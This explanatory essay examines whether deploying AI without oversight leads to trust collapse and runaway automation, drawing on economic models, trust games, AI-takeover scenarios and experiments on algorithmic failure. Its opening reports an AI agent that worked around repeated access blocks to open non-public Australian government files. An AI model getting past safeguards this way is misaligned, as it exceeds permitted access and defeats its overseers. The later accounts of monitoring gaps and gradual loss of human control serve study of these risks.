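# Trust collapse and runaway automation as risks of deploying AI without oversight

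## The argument and what would count as evidence for it

Some researchers and officials expect trust collapse and runaway automation when organisations deploy artificial intelligence (AI) without effective oversight. Trust collapse is a fall in trust so large and lasting that people withdraw even from reliable systems or institutions. Runaway automation is automation that keeps acting or spreading while nobody can effectively stop it, correct it or answer for it.

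On 18 June 2026, an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal) was researching medicine spending for OpenAI. It worked around repeated blocks and opened non-public files in an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox.

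Nobody has found that the agent took personal data. What makes the case typical of the worry is the twelve weeks.

### Trust, oversight and accountability

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system or an institution without checking each thing it does. Reliance is the act of depending, and people can rely on what they do not trust. For example, a commuter who thinks the railway is incompetent still takes the train if there is no bus. Philosophers often draw the distinction more sharply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses a person who goes hungry because a friend failed to bring the lunch they had planned, and who may reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. It would make no sense to expect an apology from a chair that broke. On this stricter view, people can trust only beings with wills, so they could trust the company behind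 an AI system but not the system itself. Surveys and experiments mostly use the looser sense, so it is somewhat unclear whether an answer to "do you trust AI?" is about the software or its makers.

Trustworthiness means being reliable, honest and competent, whether or not anyone believes it. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the common aim of raising trust, pointing out that the savers who gave their money to Bernard Madoff had too much of it. Her aim is trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", which puts trustworthiness first. She applies the same standard to audits in Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, where she holds that audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

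Under O'Neill's distinction, people who stop trusting a bad system have corrected a mistake. Their distrust becomes harmful when it spreads to reliable systems, which is why the definition of trust collapse includes withdrawal from those systems.

Oversight is the ability of people to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. Monitoring is only the watching and recording part. An organisation can log every action of an AI agent and still have no oversight if nobody reads the logs, or if those who do lack the authority to switch the agent off.

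Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision to others and bear consequences for it. In the standard analysis, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens in 2007 described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Any of these parts can be absent while the others remain. For example, a company that publishes a frank account of an accident is being open, but it is not accountable if no body can question or penalise it.

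### The argument in five steps

No single founding text sets the whole argument out. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Organisations deploy AI systems faster than they add the people and tools to monitor them.
2. Failures therefore last longer before anyone notices, and do more harm in the meantime.
3. When a failure does surface, nobody answers for it.
4. People who learn late of a long-hidden failure stop trusting the whole class of systems, good ones included.
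5. Competition keeps organisations automating anyway, so reliance grows while trust falls.

The argument draws on several fields. Human-factors researchers have studied for decades how people supervise machines, and how badly they sometimes do it. The ideas about accountability come from political science and law, those about distrust of institutions from sociology, and those about the pressure to automate from economics. Officials have taken up the argument more recently. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare breach "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

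*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) is the broadest recent academic statement of the argument. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the failures that matter most in working systems look like ordinary operation, arise across several components and institutions, and build up over time. They argue that these failures also "degrade correction" by weakening the people and procedures that would have caught them. The paper is a perspective and does not estimate how common such failures are. It is also more about correcting errors than about public opinion, and the claims about distrust and competition need other support.

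**Monitoring falls behind.** In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) explain how this happens in software teams where AI agents write code and a human reviewer must approve each change. The number of changes grows with the number of agents running in parallel, while the capacity to review them with real understanding grows at best in line with the number of reviewers. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes to understand a change can check 24 in an eight-hour day. If the agents produce 240, each change gets two minutes. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once the ratio of changes to review capacity passes some threshold, checking stops influencing the decision altogether. The reviewer keeps approving changes, so the approval record looks the same as before.

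The argument is reasoning without data, and it holds only under three conditions, all of which an organisation can change: every decision needs its own human signature, nobody is responsible for decisions in batches, and management values speed over depth. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves recommend changing the second by making someone responsible for whole batches or systems. Another possible remedy is to add automated checks, which can multiply as fast as the agents do. Romanchuk and Bondar reply that more passing checks give a hurried reviewer less reason to open the code, so the reviewer understands even less. They may well be right about understanding, but it does not follow that the system becomes less safe. If the automated checks catch the failures that matter, a system can be sound even when its reviewer understands little, just as a tax system can work when the authorities examine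 only a fraction of returns.

Two other 2026 papers extend the point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that current ways of building and deploying agents harm the ability of the people who oversee them, and warns that training could then reinforce the weakened oversight, creating a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which interactions among many agents produce patterns, such as collusion or contagion, that no single participant can observe. If such patterns are common, companies would miss them even if each monitored its own agents perfectly.

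**Failures last longer.** Kasneci and Kasneci explain this by what they call calibration debt, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Each satisfactory use raises reliance a little, and severe failures are too rare to bring it back down, so the gap may first become visible in a case with serious consequences. The opposite effect is also possible, because a widely used system has many users who might notice a fault and report it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether users can recognise a wrong output, and Kasneci and Kasneci describe the worrying failures as those that look plausible.

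Accountability for an AI system's actions can fail in several distinct ways. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines a "principal attribution failure" as a case where investigators identify the agent at fault but cannot trace it to an accountable person or organisation, perhaps because several users shared one set of credentials. Bovens's forum then has no actor to question. In what Romanchuk and Bondar call a responsibility vacuum, a named person approved the decision but never had the time or access to understand it, so the forum has an actor who cannot explain the decision. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that an employee who misuses delegated authority has something to lose, whereas the consequences of an AI system's actions fall on the people and organisations around it. The paper grants that organisational liability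 can still change what companies choose to deploy.

Philosophers and lawyers discuss a related problem called the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it seems unfair to blame any person. The claim that nobody answers for the harm is still a strong one, because some organisation has usually deployed the system, and a court or a parliament can call on it, as Australia's prime minister called on OpenAI's chief executive. This step of the argument holds only where that organisation avoids explaining itself or facing consequences.

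Distrust of one AI system might spread to all of them, and Knowles and Richards (2021) give the best-developed explanation of why in *The Sanction of Authority*. Members of the public cannot assess individual AI systems and often do not know when they have encountered one. Knowles and Richards conclude that people can relate only to "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the wider arrangement of rules and enforcement powers that governs the organisations using AI. They borrow the idea from sociological work on trust in abstract systems, in which people depend on the safeguards they suppose are in place instead of examining the system's parts. On this account, the public distrusts AI because there is no regulation that visibly works. When one AI system proves untrustworthy, people see a failure of the whole arrangement and suspect every other system under it.

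The theory fits the fourth step imperfectly. Knowles and Richards think the public started from a trust deficit, built up by old stories of machines that escape control and by marketing that presents AI as magic. If so, trust cannot fall very far. They also do not expect the discovery of a harmful system to damage trust in itself. They advise regulators and companies to acknowledge publicly when they detect and withdraw such a system, because visible enforcement shows that the rules work, and they think hiding bad systems erodes trust. If they are right, finding, announcing and punishing a failure could leave trust higher than before. Their paper is theoretical and does not test these claims.

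Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, trace distrust to the institution using a technology rather than to the technology itself. They draw on the recreancy theorem from sociology, which holds that people accept a risky technology if they believe the institution running it is competent and honest. When an institution hides how its automated decisions work, the public can no longer identify, challenge and correct unfair ones. Their example is the Los Angeles Police Department's use of predictive policing. Somebody who learned of its faults might reasonably conclude that the department was untrustworthy, and think no worse of AI in hospitals. It is therefore an open question whether distrust attaches to the institution or to the technology, and the trust-collapse argument requires that it attach to the technology.

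### Why the two outcomes pull against each other

If people stop trusting AI, they will presumably use less of it, and automation will slow down. Knowles and Richards observe that much research on trustworthy AI assumes this, treating trust as a condition of adoption. Harper and Weber at least partly share this assumption, writing that public trust often influences whether an automated system survives. If they are right, a society that lost trust in AI early enough would be fairly safe from runaway automation.

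Trust collapse and runaway automation can occur together only if reliance on AI can grow while trust in it falls. Knowles and Richards give the main reason why it might: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." A loan applicant does not choose the algorithm that scores the application, and cannot avoid it by changing banks if every bank uses one. The bank chooses the algorithm, with its own costs and competitors in mind. Public distrust then has no effect on the market, and competition can continue to drive automation.

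They were writing in 2021, however, before chatbots gave much of the public an AI product that people could choose whether to use. Distrust can reduce demand for such products. The combined argument therefore predicts that people should withdraw from AI where the choice is theirs, while automation keeps growing where somebody else chooses for them. But distrustful citizens can vote even where they cannot shop elsewhere, and a legislature that responds to them may restrain automation where the market does not.

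The argument also requires people to trust AI too much at first, which lets failures continue, and too little later. Evidence that people accept wrong answers from a machine therefore supports an early step in the argument but does not bear directly on collapse. A fall in trust after a period of overreliance may only be the correction O'Neill would welcome.

### Three tests

The evidence on these questions is of many different kinds, and three tests help judge how much each piece supports the argument.

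A failure supports the argument only if oversight was missing, so a system that failed while people were watching it closely doesn't count. A human signature isn't enough to show that there was oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer exists but can't, in practice, judge independently. They suggest measuring this, for instance by how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the machine, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. A high approval rate alone is ambiguous, because the system may be very good or the reviewer may not be checking. Late oversight also differs from none, as when OpenAI itself found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review.

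O'Neill explains in *A Point of View*, an essay for the BBC, why ordinary opinion polls are poor evidence about trust. Pollsters ask whether people trust teachers, for example, but a sensible person might trust one teacher to teach maths and not to drive the school minibus. A low trust score for "AI" has the same defect. Evidence of collapse would have to show that trust fell from an earlier level, that it stayed low for some time, and that people stopped using systems that work. Evidence of runaway automation would have to show that nobody could stop the system, correct it or answer for it. Growth in automation is not enough, and neither is a faulty system that its owner shuts down after a month.

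Loss of trust in AI, or damage done by an automated system, may have causes other than a lack of oversight. People may trust AI less because they fear for their jobs or dislike AI companies, and a badly designed system may do as much damage under close watch as under none. The most useful evidence would compare the same system with and without oversight, but such comparisons are rare outside the laboratory.

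No kind of evidence passes all three tests easily. Formal models can show whether the conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and which assumption matters most, but not whether the assumptions are true. Experiments are best at ruling out other causes, because the researcher decides who encounters a failure, but most are short, and a lower trust rating at the end of a session is a long way from a collapse. Official inquiries can often compel documents and witnesses, so they can establish in detail who knew what. But governments tend to order them after disasters, which makes them a poor guide to how often oversight works. Incident reports prove that something can happen, but the company responsible often writes them, and they don't show how often it happens unless the company also counts the runs without incident.

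Measurements from working systems in trading, hiring or publishing record behaviour, so they bear most directly on whether automation keeps spreading. But many things change at once in a working market, which makes causes hard to isolate. Surveys can track distrust across a population for years, but they reveal little about what causes it or what people do as a result. Court cases show who was held responsible in a particular dispute, but they leave out people who never learned that a machine had decided against them.

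## Theoretical models of trust, checking and competition

Economists modelled trust collapse long before anyone applied the model to AI. In 1970 the American economist George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars, where a lemon is a bad car that looks like a good one. Only the seller knows whether a car is a lemon. Buyers therefore offer a price that suits an average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality falls. Akerlof showed that this can continue until nobody sells a good car.

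### How a market loses its reliable suppliers

The same reasoning applies to companies that sell AI agents, because customers cannot easily see how well a supplier monitors its agents. Suppose half the suppliers are reliable. Their service is worth $100 to a buyer and costs them $70 to provide, partly because they pay people to monitor the agents. The other half do no monitoring, and their service is worth $20 and costs them $5. A buyer who cannot tell the two kinds apart gets $60 of value on average, so will pay at most $60. At that price the reliable suppliers lose $10 on every sale, and they leave the market. Buyers then know that the remaining suppliers are unreliable, and they pay at most $20.

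The buyers' distrust is reasonable, but it loses the market two-thirds of the value it could produce. A sale by a reliable supplier creates 30 dollars of value (100 minus 70), while a sale by an unreliable one creates 15. The loss can also be sudden, because reliable suppliers stay only as long as buyers will pay 70, which requires at least 62.5 per cent of suppliers to be reliable. Buyers will pay up to 72 when 65 per cent are reliable, but only 68 when 60 per cent are, and at that price every reliable supplier leaves. The collapse tends to last because a reliable newcomer would then be offered 20, like everyone else.

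A perfect test of each supplier could save the market if it were cheap enough. Half the suppliers fail the test, so a buyer needs two tests on average to find a reliable one. The buyer gains at most 30 from the purchase, when the supplier charges only its cost of 70, and so can afford at most 15 per test. If only one supplier in ten were reliable, the buyer would need ten tests on average and could afford at most 3 for each. Tests therefore have to be cheaper when reliable suppliers are rarer. Buyers can reduce the cost by sharing results. An audit that costs 1,500 dollars is too expensive for one buyer, but 100 buyers who share it pay 15 each. Akerlof discussed guarantees, brand names and licences, which also spare buyers from testing for themselves.

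In this example, automation continues after trust collapses. The unreliable suppliers keep selling because buyers will still pay 10 dollars for a service worth 20 dollars to them. These customers depend on AI that they rightly distrust, as the argument about trust collapse and runaway automation assumes. This outcome doesn't occur if the bad service is worth less to buyers than the 5 dollars it costs to provide, because the market then closes altogether.

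### When a user stops checking

Someone who already uses an AI agent has to decide whether to check each action it has taken, whereas Akerlof's buyer checks a supplier before buying. If a check catches every failure, checking saves the user money only when the probability of failure multiplied by the user's own loss from a failure exceeds the cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs 2 dollars, 1 action in 100 fails, and each failure does 1,000 dollars of harm, of which the user bears 100. Skipping the check costs the user 1 dollar on average (one-hundredth of 100), which is less than 2, so a sensible user skips it. Everyone together loses 10 dollars on average, five times what the check would have cost. Over 1,000 actions, the costs in dollars are:

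| | User pays | Others pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Check nothing | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The user in this example is neither lazy nor overconfident, so training people to be more careful would not help much. It would help more to make the user bear a larger share of the loss. Checking would break even if the user bore 200 dollars of each failure instead of 100, and would be worthwhile above that. The law would not have to charge the user for the whole harm. But if the check caught only half of all failures, the user would have to bear 400 dollars for checking to break even.

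Making the system more reliable can increase the harm. If 5 actions in 100 failed, the user would lose an average of 5 dollars per skipped check, so they would check everything, at a total cost of 2 dollars per action. If the failure rate improves to 1 in 100, the user stops checking, and the total cost to the user and everyone else rises to 10 dollars per action. At failure rates between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500, the user saves money by not checking, but the total cost is higher than if they checked everything. Below 1 in 500, not checking also lowers the total cost.

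The calculation assumes that users know the failure rate, but real users have to guess it. If a system fails on average once in 100 actions, more than a third of users will see no failure in their first 100, and may reasonably conclude that it hardly ever fails. Bearing the full loss also doesn't guarantee that users will be careful. In 2012, for example, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 400 million dollars.

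### How long harmful actions stay hidden

An organisation can review a sample of its agents' actions rather than all or none of them. Suppose the agents take 5,000 actions a day, staff review 200 of them at random, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. The agents then take a harmful action every two days on average. Because staff review only 4 per cent of actions, it takes about 50 days on average before a harmful one appears in the sample, and by then the agents have taken about 25. There is a 37 per cent chance that staff have still found none after 50 days, and a 10 per cent chance that they have found none after 115 days.

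If the organisation expands to 50,000 actions a day and hires no more reviewers, the wait until the first discovery is still 50 days, because it depends only on how many actions people review and how common harmful ones are. But the number of harmful actions before that discovery rises from 25 to 250, and a manager who tracked only the time to detection would miss the increase.

Reviewers can find harmful actions much sooner if an automated filter, rather than random sampling, chooses the 200 actions they check. If the filter's selection included 80 per cent of the harmful actions, the wait would fall to two and a half days, but this requires harmful actions to differ from ordinary ones in ways the filter can detect. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a harmful action when they see it, and automation bias makes this more likely. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions in a random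 sample, the average wait doubles to 100 days.

A failure can stay hidden for weeks even if nobody conceals it and the reviewers do their job properly. This supports the claim that failures last longer when reviewers check only a small sample, at least for failures that nobody outside the organisation would notice. If a customer complains the same day, the size of the sample hardly matters.

### Trust as a way to save on checks

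A developer may respond to how closely its users check, which the arithmetic so far does not include. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, model this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better if they cooperate throughout. Their example is a virtual sales agent on a shopping website. The agent cooperates by recommending what the customer wants and cheats by pushing extras, and the customer cooperates by continuing to use it.

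When both cooperate, each gains 1 point per round. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both defect, neither gets anything. Finding out what the other player did costs 0.25. The players choose among five strategies:

- always cooperate, without checking
- always defect, without checking
- tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, checks every round and copies the other player's last move
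- trusting cooperation, which begins as tit-for-tat but, once the other player's good moves outnumber the bad by three, cooperates unconditionally and checks only a quarter of the time, returning to tit-for-tat if a check reveals cheating
- trust-based defection, which behaves well until the same threshold and then cheats

Han and colleagues then use a method from evolutionary game theory. They simulate 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better, and measure how much of the time each strategy prevails.

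Over 50 rounds, tit-for-tat loses 12.5 points to checks, while trusting cooperation loses about 3.7. Trust survives in the model because of this saving. Trusting cooperation is the most common strategy when each check deducts up to about 0.3 points, but permanent defection takes over when the deduction is high. Trust does best in long relationships. In short ones with very high stakes, players who feign good behaviour and then cheat do best by far.

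Han and colleagues also find that people can trust too much. A player who checks a quarter of the time catches a cheat after four rounds on average, which is too soon for cheating to be profitable in a long relationship. With the same payoffs and 50 rounds, cheating becomes more profitable than honesty once the other player checks about one round in 30 or less. When checking reduces a player's payoff only slightly and trusting players rarely check, the population cooperates less than it would if nobody used trust-based strategies.

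They assume that a check always reveals the truth, although a check could miss an AI system's errors when they look plausible. They also treat players as interchangeable, but a user and an AI company have very different options. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors again include Han and Powers, models users and developers separately. Users decide whether to adopt a developer's AI and how often to check it, and developers decide whether to make it safe. Safe AI is worth 4 points to the user in each round and costs the developer an extra 0.5. In most of the simulations, unsafe AI leaves the user 0.8 points worse off. A developer that sells unsafe AI pays a penalty, which represents regulation.

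In the model, the market can settle into three outcomes: developers make safe AI and everyone uses it, developers make unsafe AI and nobody uses it, or developers make unsafe AI and everyone uses it. The safe outcome is stable if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety. Low checking costs can have a similar effect. In a simulation with a penalty of only 0.1, developers still came to make safe AI when checks cost little, because enough users detected unsafe AI and stopped using it.

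When each check reduced a user's payoff by 0.5 in the same simulation, behavior cycled. Users checked less once developers behaved safely, developers then cut corners, and users started checking more again. When each check reduced the payoff by 1, a quarter of what safe AI was worth, most users at first adopted the AI without checking. Developers exploited them, and users abandoned AI altogether. This second result is the closest in the formal literature to people trusting AI too much and then too little, and it doesn't depend on panic or irrationality.

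But the model also confirms that trust collapse and runaway automation are hard to combine, because no single set of payoffs makes both stable. Trust collapse, where nobody uses AI, is stable only if unsafe AI leaves its users worse off than no AI. Runaway automation, where everybody uses unsafe AI, is stable only if unsafe AI leaves them better off than no AI and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety.

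In this model the harm falls on the user, but in the earlier example with the 1,000-dollar failures, nine-tenths of it fell on other people. In such cases, unsafe AI can benefit the company that uses it while being a net loss for society, and the company will keep using it however much the public distrusts it.

### Who makes the regulator do its job

That model sets a fixed penalty for unsafe AI, which assumes that someone will always impose it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) includes regulators as players with their own interests, which is realistic if governments hand enforcement to private auditors. A regulator receives funding whenever users adopt AI, and enforcing the rules costs it money. In the basic version of the game, it receives the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it is always better off not enforcing them. Developers then ignore the rules,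 however severe the official punishment. Users adopt the AI only if even an unsafe system is of some use to them.

One of two remedies that Alalawi and colleagues try is to pay regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers. This works for a while, but once developers comply, regulators have no bonus to earn and stop enforcing, and developers return to unsafe practices. In some runs this cycle repeats forever while users trust the AI throughout, so their trust does not indicate whether it is safe.

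The other remedy is to publish how well each regulator performs, so that users can refuse AI overseen by a bad regulator and a lax regulator loses its funding. This produces safe AI and lasting trust when enforcement costs 0.5 points and funding is worth 4, but it fails when enforcement costs 5. The failure follows almost directly from the chosen numbers, since no regulator can survive by spending more than it earns. High enforcement costs are still a practical concern, because evaluating advanced AI requires expensive computers and scarce experts. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments invest in both.

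The remedy depends on users being able to opt out, but Knowles and Richards point out that members of the public mostly cannot. Someone whose benefits claim goes through an algorithm still has to make the claim, even after reading that the regulator is useless.

### Why lost trust may not come back

In Han and colleagues' game, one good move adds as much to trust as one bad move takes away. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust in real institutions is easier to lose than to gain. In a study he reported, 103 college students imagined living near a nuclear power plant and rated how much each of 45 possible news events would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They rated bad news as having a much larger effect than good news.

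Slovic gave several reasons. Bad events tend to be definite, like an accident or a lie, whereas good performance is mostly a long stretch in which nothing happens. People also give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more credible. Distrust also persists because people who avoid an institution never have the experiences that might change their minds. Bashir and colleagues' model has a similar effect, in that users who never adopt AI never check whether it has improved and so would not find out. Some other users stop adopting AI after three bad rounds but still check occasionally, and they can come back.

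If Slovic is right, a market that has lost its users' trust will recover more slowly than in the trust games, and may not recover at all. His evidence is fairly weak for such a strong conclusion. The students were guessing how they would react to imaginary news, and it is hard to judge which piece of good news is equivalent to a given accident. The public may also have had fixed views about nuclear power that it does not have about AI.

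The only good news on the list that made a large difference to the students was the creation of an oversight board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close the plant if they thought it unsafe.

### Why firms delegate more than they would like

Competition between the organisations that deploy AI could keep automation growing even where users and the public would prefer more restraint. For example, two rival firms might each earn 10 million dollars a year while their staff review what their AI agents do. Dropping the review makes a firm faster and lowers its costs. If only one firm drops it, that firm takes customers from its rival and earns 12 million, while the rival earns 4 million. If both drop it, neither gains customers, accidents become more common, and each earns 7 million. Each firm earns more by dropping the review whatever the other does (12 million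 instead of 10 million if the other keeps it, and 7 million instead of 4 million if the other drops it), so both drop it and each earns 3 million less than before. Both would therefore welcome a rule requiring the review.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about the whole economy. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supply chains, so firms with strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. A company can also copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and AI has few such costs. Firms that expect to automate a job also stop training people to do it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss this loss of human skills in general, but it matters especially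 for oversight, because a firm that has stopped training people in a job will eventually have nobody who can judge how well the AI does it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers can strike, consumers can take their money elsewhere, and governments depend on taxes from people's labour. As AI replaces that labour, people lose these means of influence, and companies can use their growing wealth to shape the laws that might restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and possibly in extinction, even if no AI system seizes power.

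*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how competition might lead to runaway automation. In his story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that do not fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another, forming what he calls a production web, which eventually needs nobody outside it. Governments cannot follow what the firms are doing. By the time people want to stop the firms, they depend on them for basic needs, and the firms eventually use up resources that people need to live. Critch tells the story three times, first with managers automated first, then with engineers automated first, and then with banks and regulators that try harder to keep up. All three versions end the same way because the companies face the same competitive pressure. He concludes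 that correcting or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not be enough, and that people would have to change the conditions under which companies compete.

Readers of the essay objected that an AI system that served its owners faithfully would warn them of all this. Critch replied that a company's board could lose control even if the system never disobeyed. In his example, the board's regular meetings with an automated chief executive slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system warns that it will then serve the board less well, but the board insists because rival boards are doing the same.

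In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that people might notice only vaguely that something is wrong, because AI will be best at goals that are easy to measure. It will be better at lowering the number of reported crimes than at preventing crime, and better at raising people's reported satisfaction than at improving their lives. In his scenario, the figures look good while actual conditions get worse, though many people do become richer for a time. Some countries may slow down, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. He also describes a more violent ending, in which a war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts many automated systems in conditions they were not trained for, and their failures cause further failures.

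In all of these accounts, automation can run away without trust collapsing. Critch's companies supply abundant cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they have harmed anyone, and Christiano expects real disagreement over whether things are going badly. If anything, the accounts suggest that runaway automation is more likely while people are content. They also give a reason why distrust, if it did develop, might not be enough to slow automation.

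These accounts are also stories and chains of reasoning, and they contain no estimate of how much speed a firm gains by giving up oversight, though the whole argument depends on it. In the example of the two firms, suppose the law made each firm that dropped its review pay another $4 million for accidents whose cost now falls on outsiders. A firm that dropped its review would then earn $8 million against a careful rival and $3 million against a careless one. It would earn $10 million and $4 million if it kept the review, so neither firm would have a financial reason to drop it, whatever its rival did.

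### The "normal technology" reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to notice failures and respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades and under human control. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, separates the invention of a method from its development into products and from their spread, and points to a "big gap between models and products". Organisations have to change how they work before they can use a new technology well, and they tend to move slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

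Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may race to cut safety. They point out that this has happened many times, for example in American steamboats, mining and meatpacking, because companies could leave others to bear the cost. Regulation that shifted the cost back onto the companies ended the races. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that oversight puts companies at much of a disadvantage. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise closed after serious accidents. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business.

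The historical record is good evidence that governments can end a race once the damage is visible, as it is when a steamboat explodes or a self-driving car crashes with the company's name on it. It is weaker evidence about hidden failures, which matter most to the argument about missing oversight. An AI agent that opens files it should not, or a scoring system that rejects the wrong applicants, may leave nothing for outsiders to see, and regulators cannot charge a company for harm that nobody has found.

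*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) criticises the reply on different grounds. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound as far as it goes, since slow change gives people time to respond but doesn't ensure that they can. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a defence of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, complains that people answer worries about one part of society by pointing to another. They say that states can regulate the economy, culture can influence states, and economic power can shape culture. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but AI may be reducing the need for people in all these areas at once.

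In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) takes a sociological view of two pessimistic accounts, one by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one, and finds that every feedback in them makes matters worse. In both, people lose power step by step without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked conflict, organised resistance and changes of direction. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI alone to cause upheaval before any such system exists. His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their wealth to influence politics. But they give much more attention to the pressures that take power from people than to how people might resist.

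Jedlička also cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers panic, believing it will fail. Similarly, a reliable AI supplier could become unable to pay for its monitoring if enough customers left for fear that others would. That collapse of trust would slow automation, whereas public distrust has little effect in the competition scenarios.

### What the models cannot settle

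Han, Alalawi, Bashir and their colleagues chose the payoffs in their games rather than estimating them from data. The results depend heavily on those payoffs and on how the simulated people learn. With the same payoffs and a checking cost of 1, the market in Bashir and colleagues' model collapsed when users copied their more successful neighbours, but developers mostly kept making safe AI when users learned by trial and error from their own experience, because a minority of users kept checking. Nobody knows which way of learning better describes a hospital choosing diagnostic software.

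The models also do not specify how quickly events would unfold. A simulation can show that trust eventually disappears, but its rounds do not correspond to days or years, so it cannot show whether regulators would have time to act. The competition stories give no dates. None of the trust games include rival developers who win customers by working faster, so no model here combines distrustful users with the race between firms.

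Above all, each model assumes either that distrust of one supplier spreads to others or that it doesn't. In Akerlof's model, buyers cannot tell suppliers apart, so bad suppliers hurt good ones from the start. In the trust games, users distrust a particular developer, and one company's cheating does not directly damage another's reputation. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how people react when an AI system fails them.

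## Experiments on how trust responds to AI failures

Experiments suggest that people who see one AI system fail come to distrust other AI systems, and that they generalize less when a human official makes the same mistakes.

### Whether one failure spreads to other systems

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

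In the first experiment, 205 people read a news article about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the second group rated a person doing the same job. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

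That gap is about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small, but it appeared repeatedly. The two scores were 4.81 and 4.30 in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans, and 5.30 and 4.78 among 202 people with a background in computing or high technology. In another experiment, people who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI generalised from the failure as much as those who scored badly. People uncomfortable with new technology generalised more.

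Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as much alike. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing the same job in different states at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. This difference accounted statistically for about 70 per cent of the effect. In a further test, the researchers told some participants that the states hired different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common. This shrank the gap between algorithm and person from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

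People seem to start from something like Akerlof's assumption that they cannot tell one supplier from another, but they drop it easily when they have a reason to. The experiments also bear on whether people distrust the technology or the institution using it. Suspicion spread more readily between algorithms than between brands. When 299 people read about the same failure by an algorithm, a person or a brand, they rated the chance that another of the same kind would fail at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands.

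Longoni and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to apply for public services, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). People who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply for disability benefits than those who had read about a person's (3.15 against 2.63). The gap was larger for family assistance (3.97 against 2.93) and consumer protection (4.36 against 3.56). In a separate experiment about predicting child abuse, participants rated their trust in another police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person.

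These gaps look like the withdrawal that the trust-collapse argument predicts, but every participant read about a failure. Without a comparison group that did not, the experiments cannot show how far trust fell, and people may have preferred a human official all along. The results on public services hint at such a preference, because the expectation of further errors accounted for only a quarter to a third of the difference in willingness to apply.

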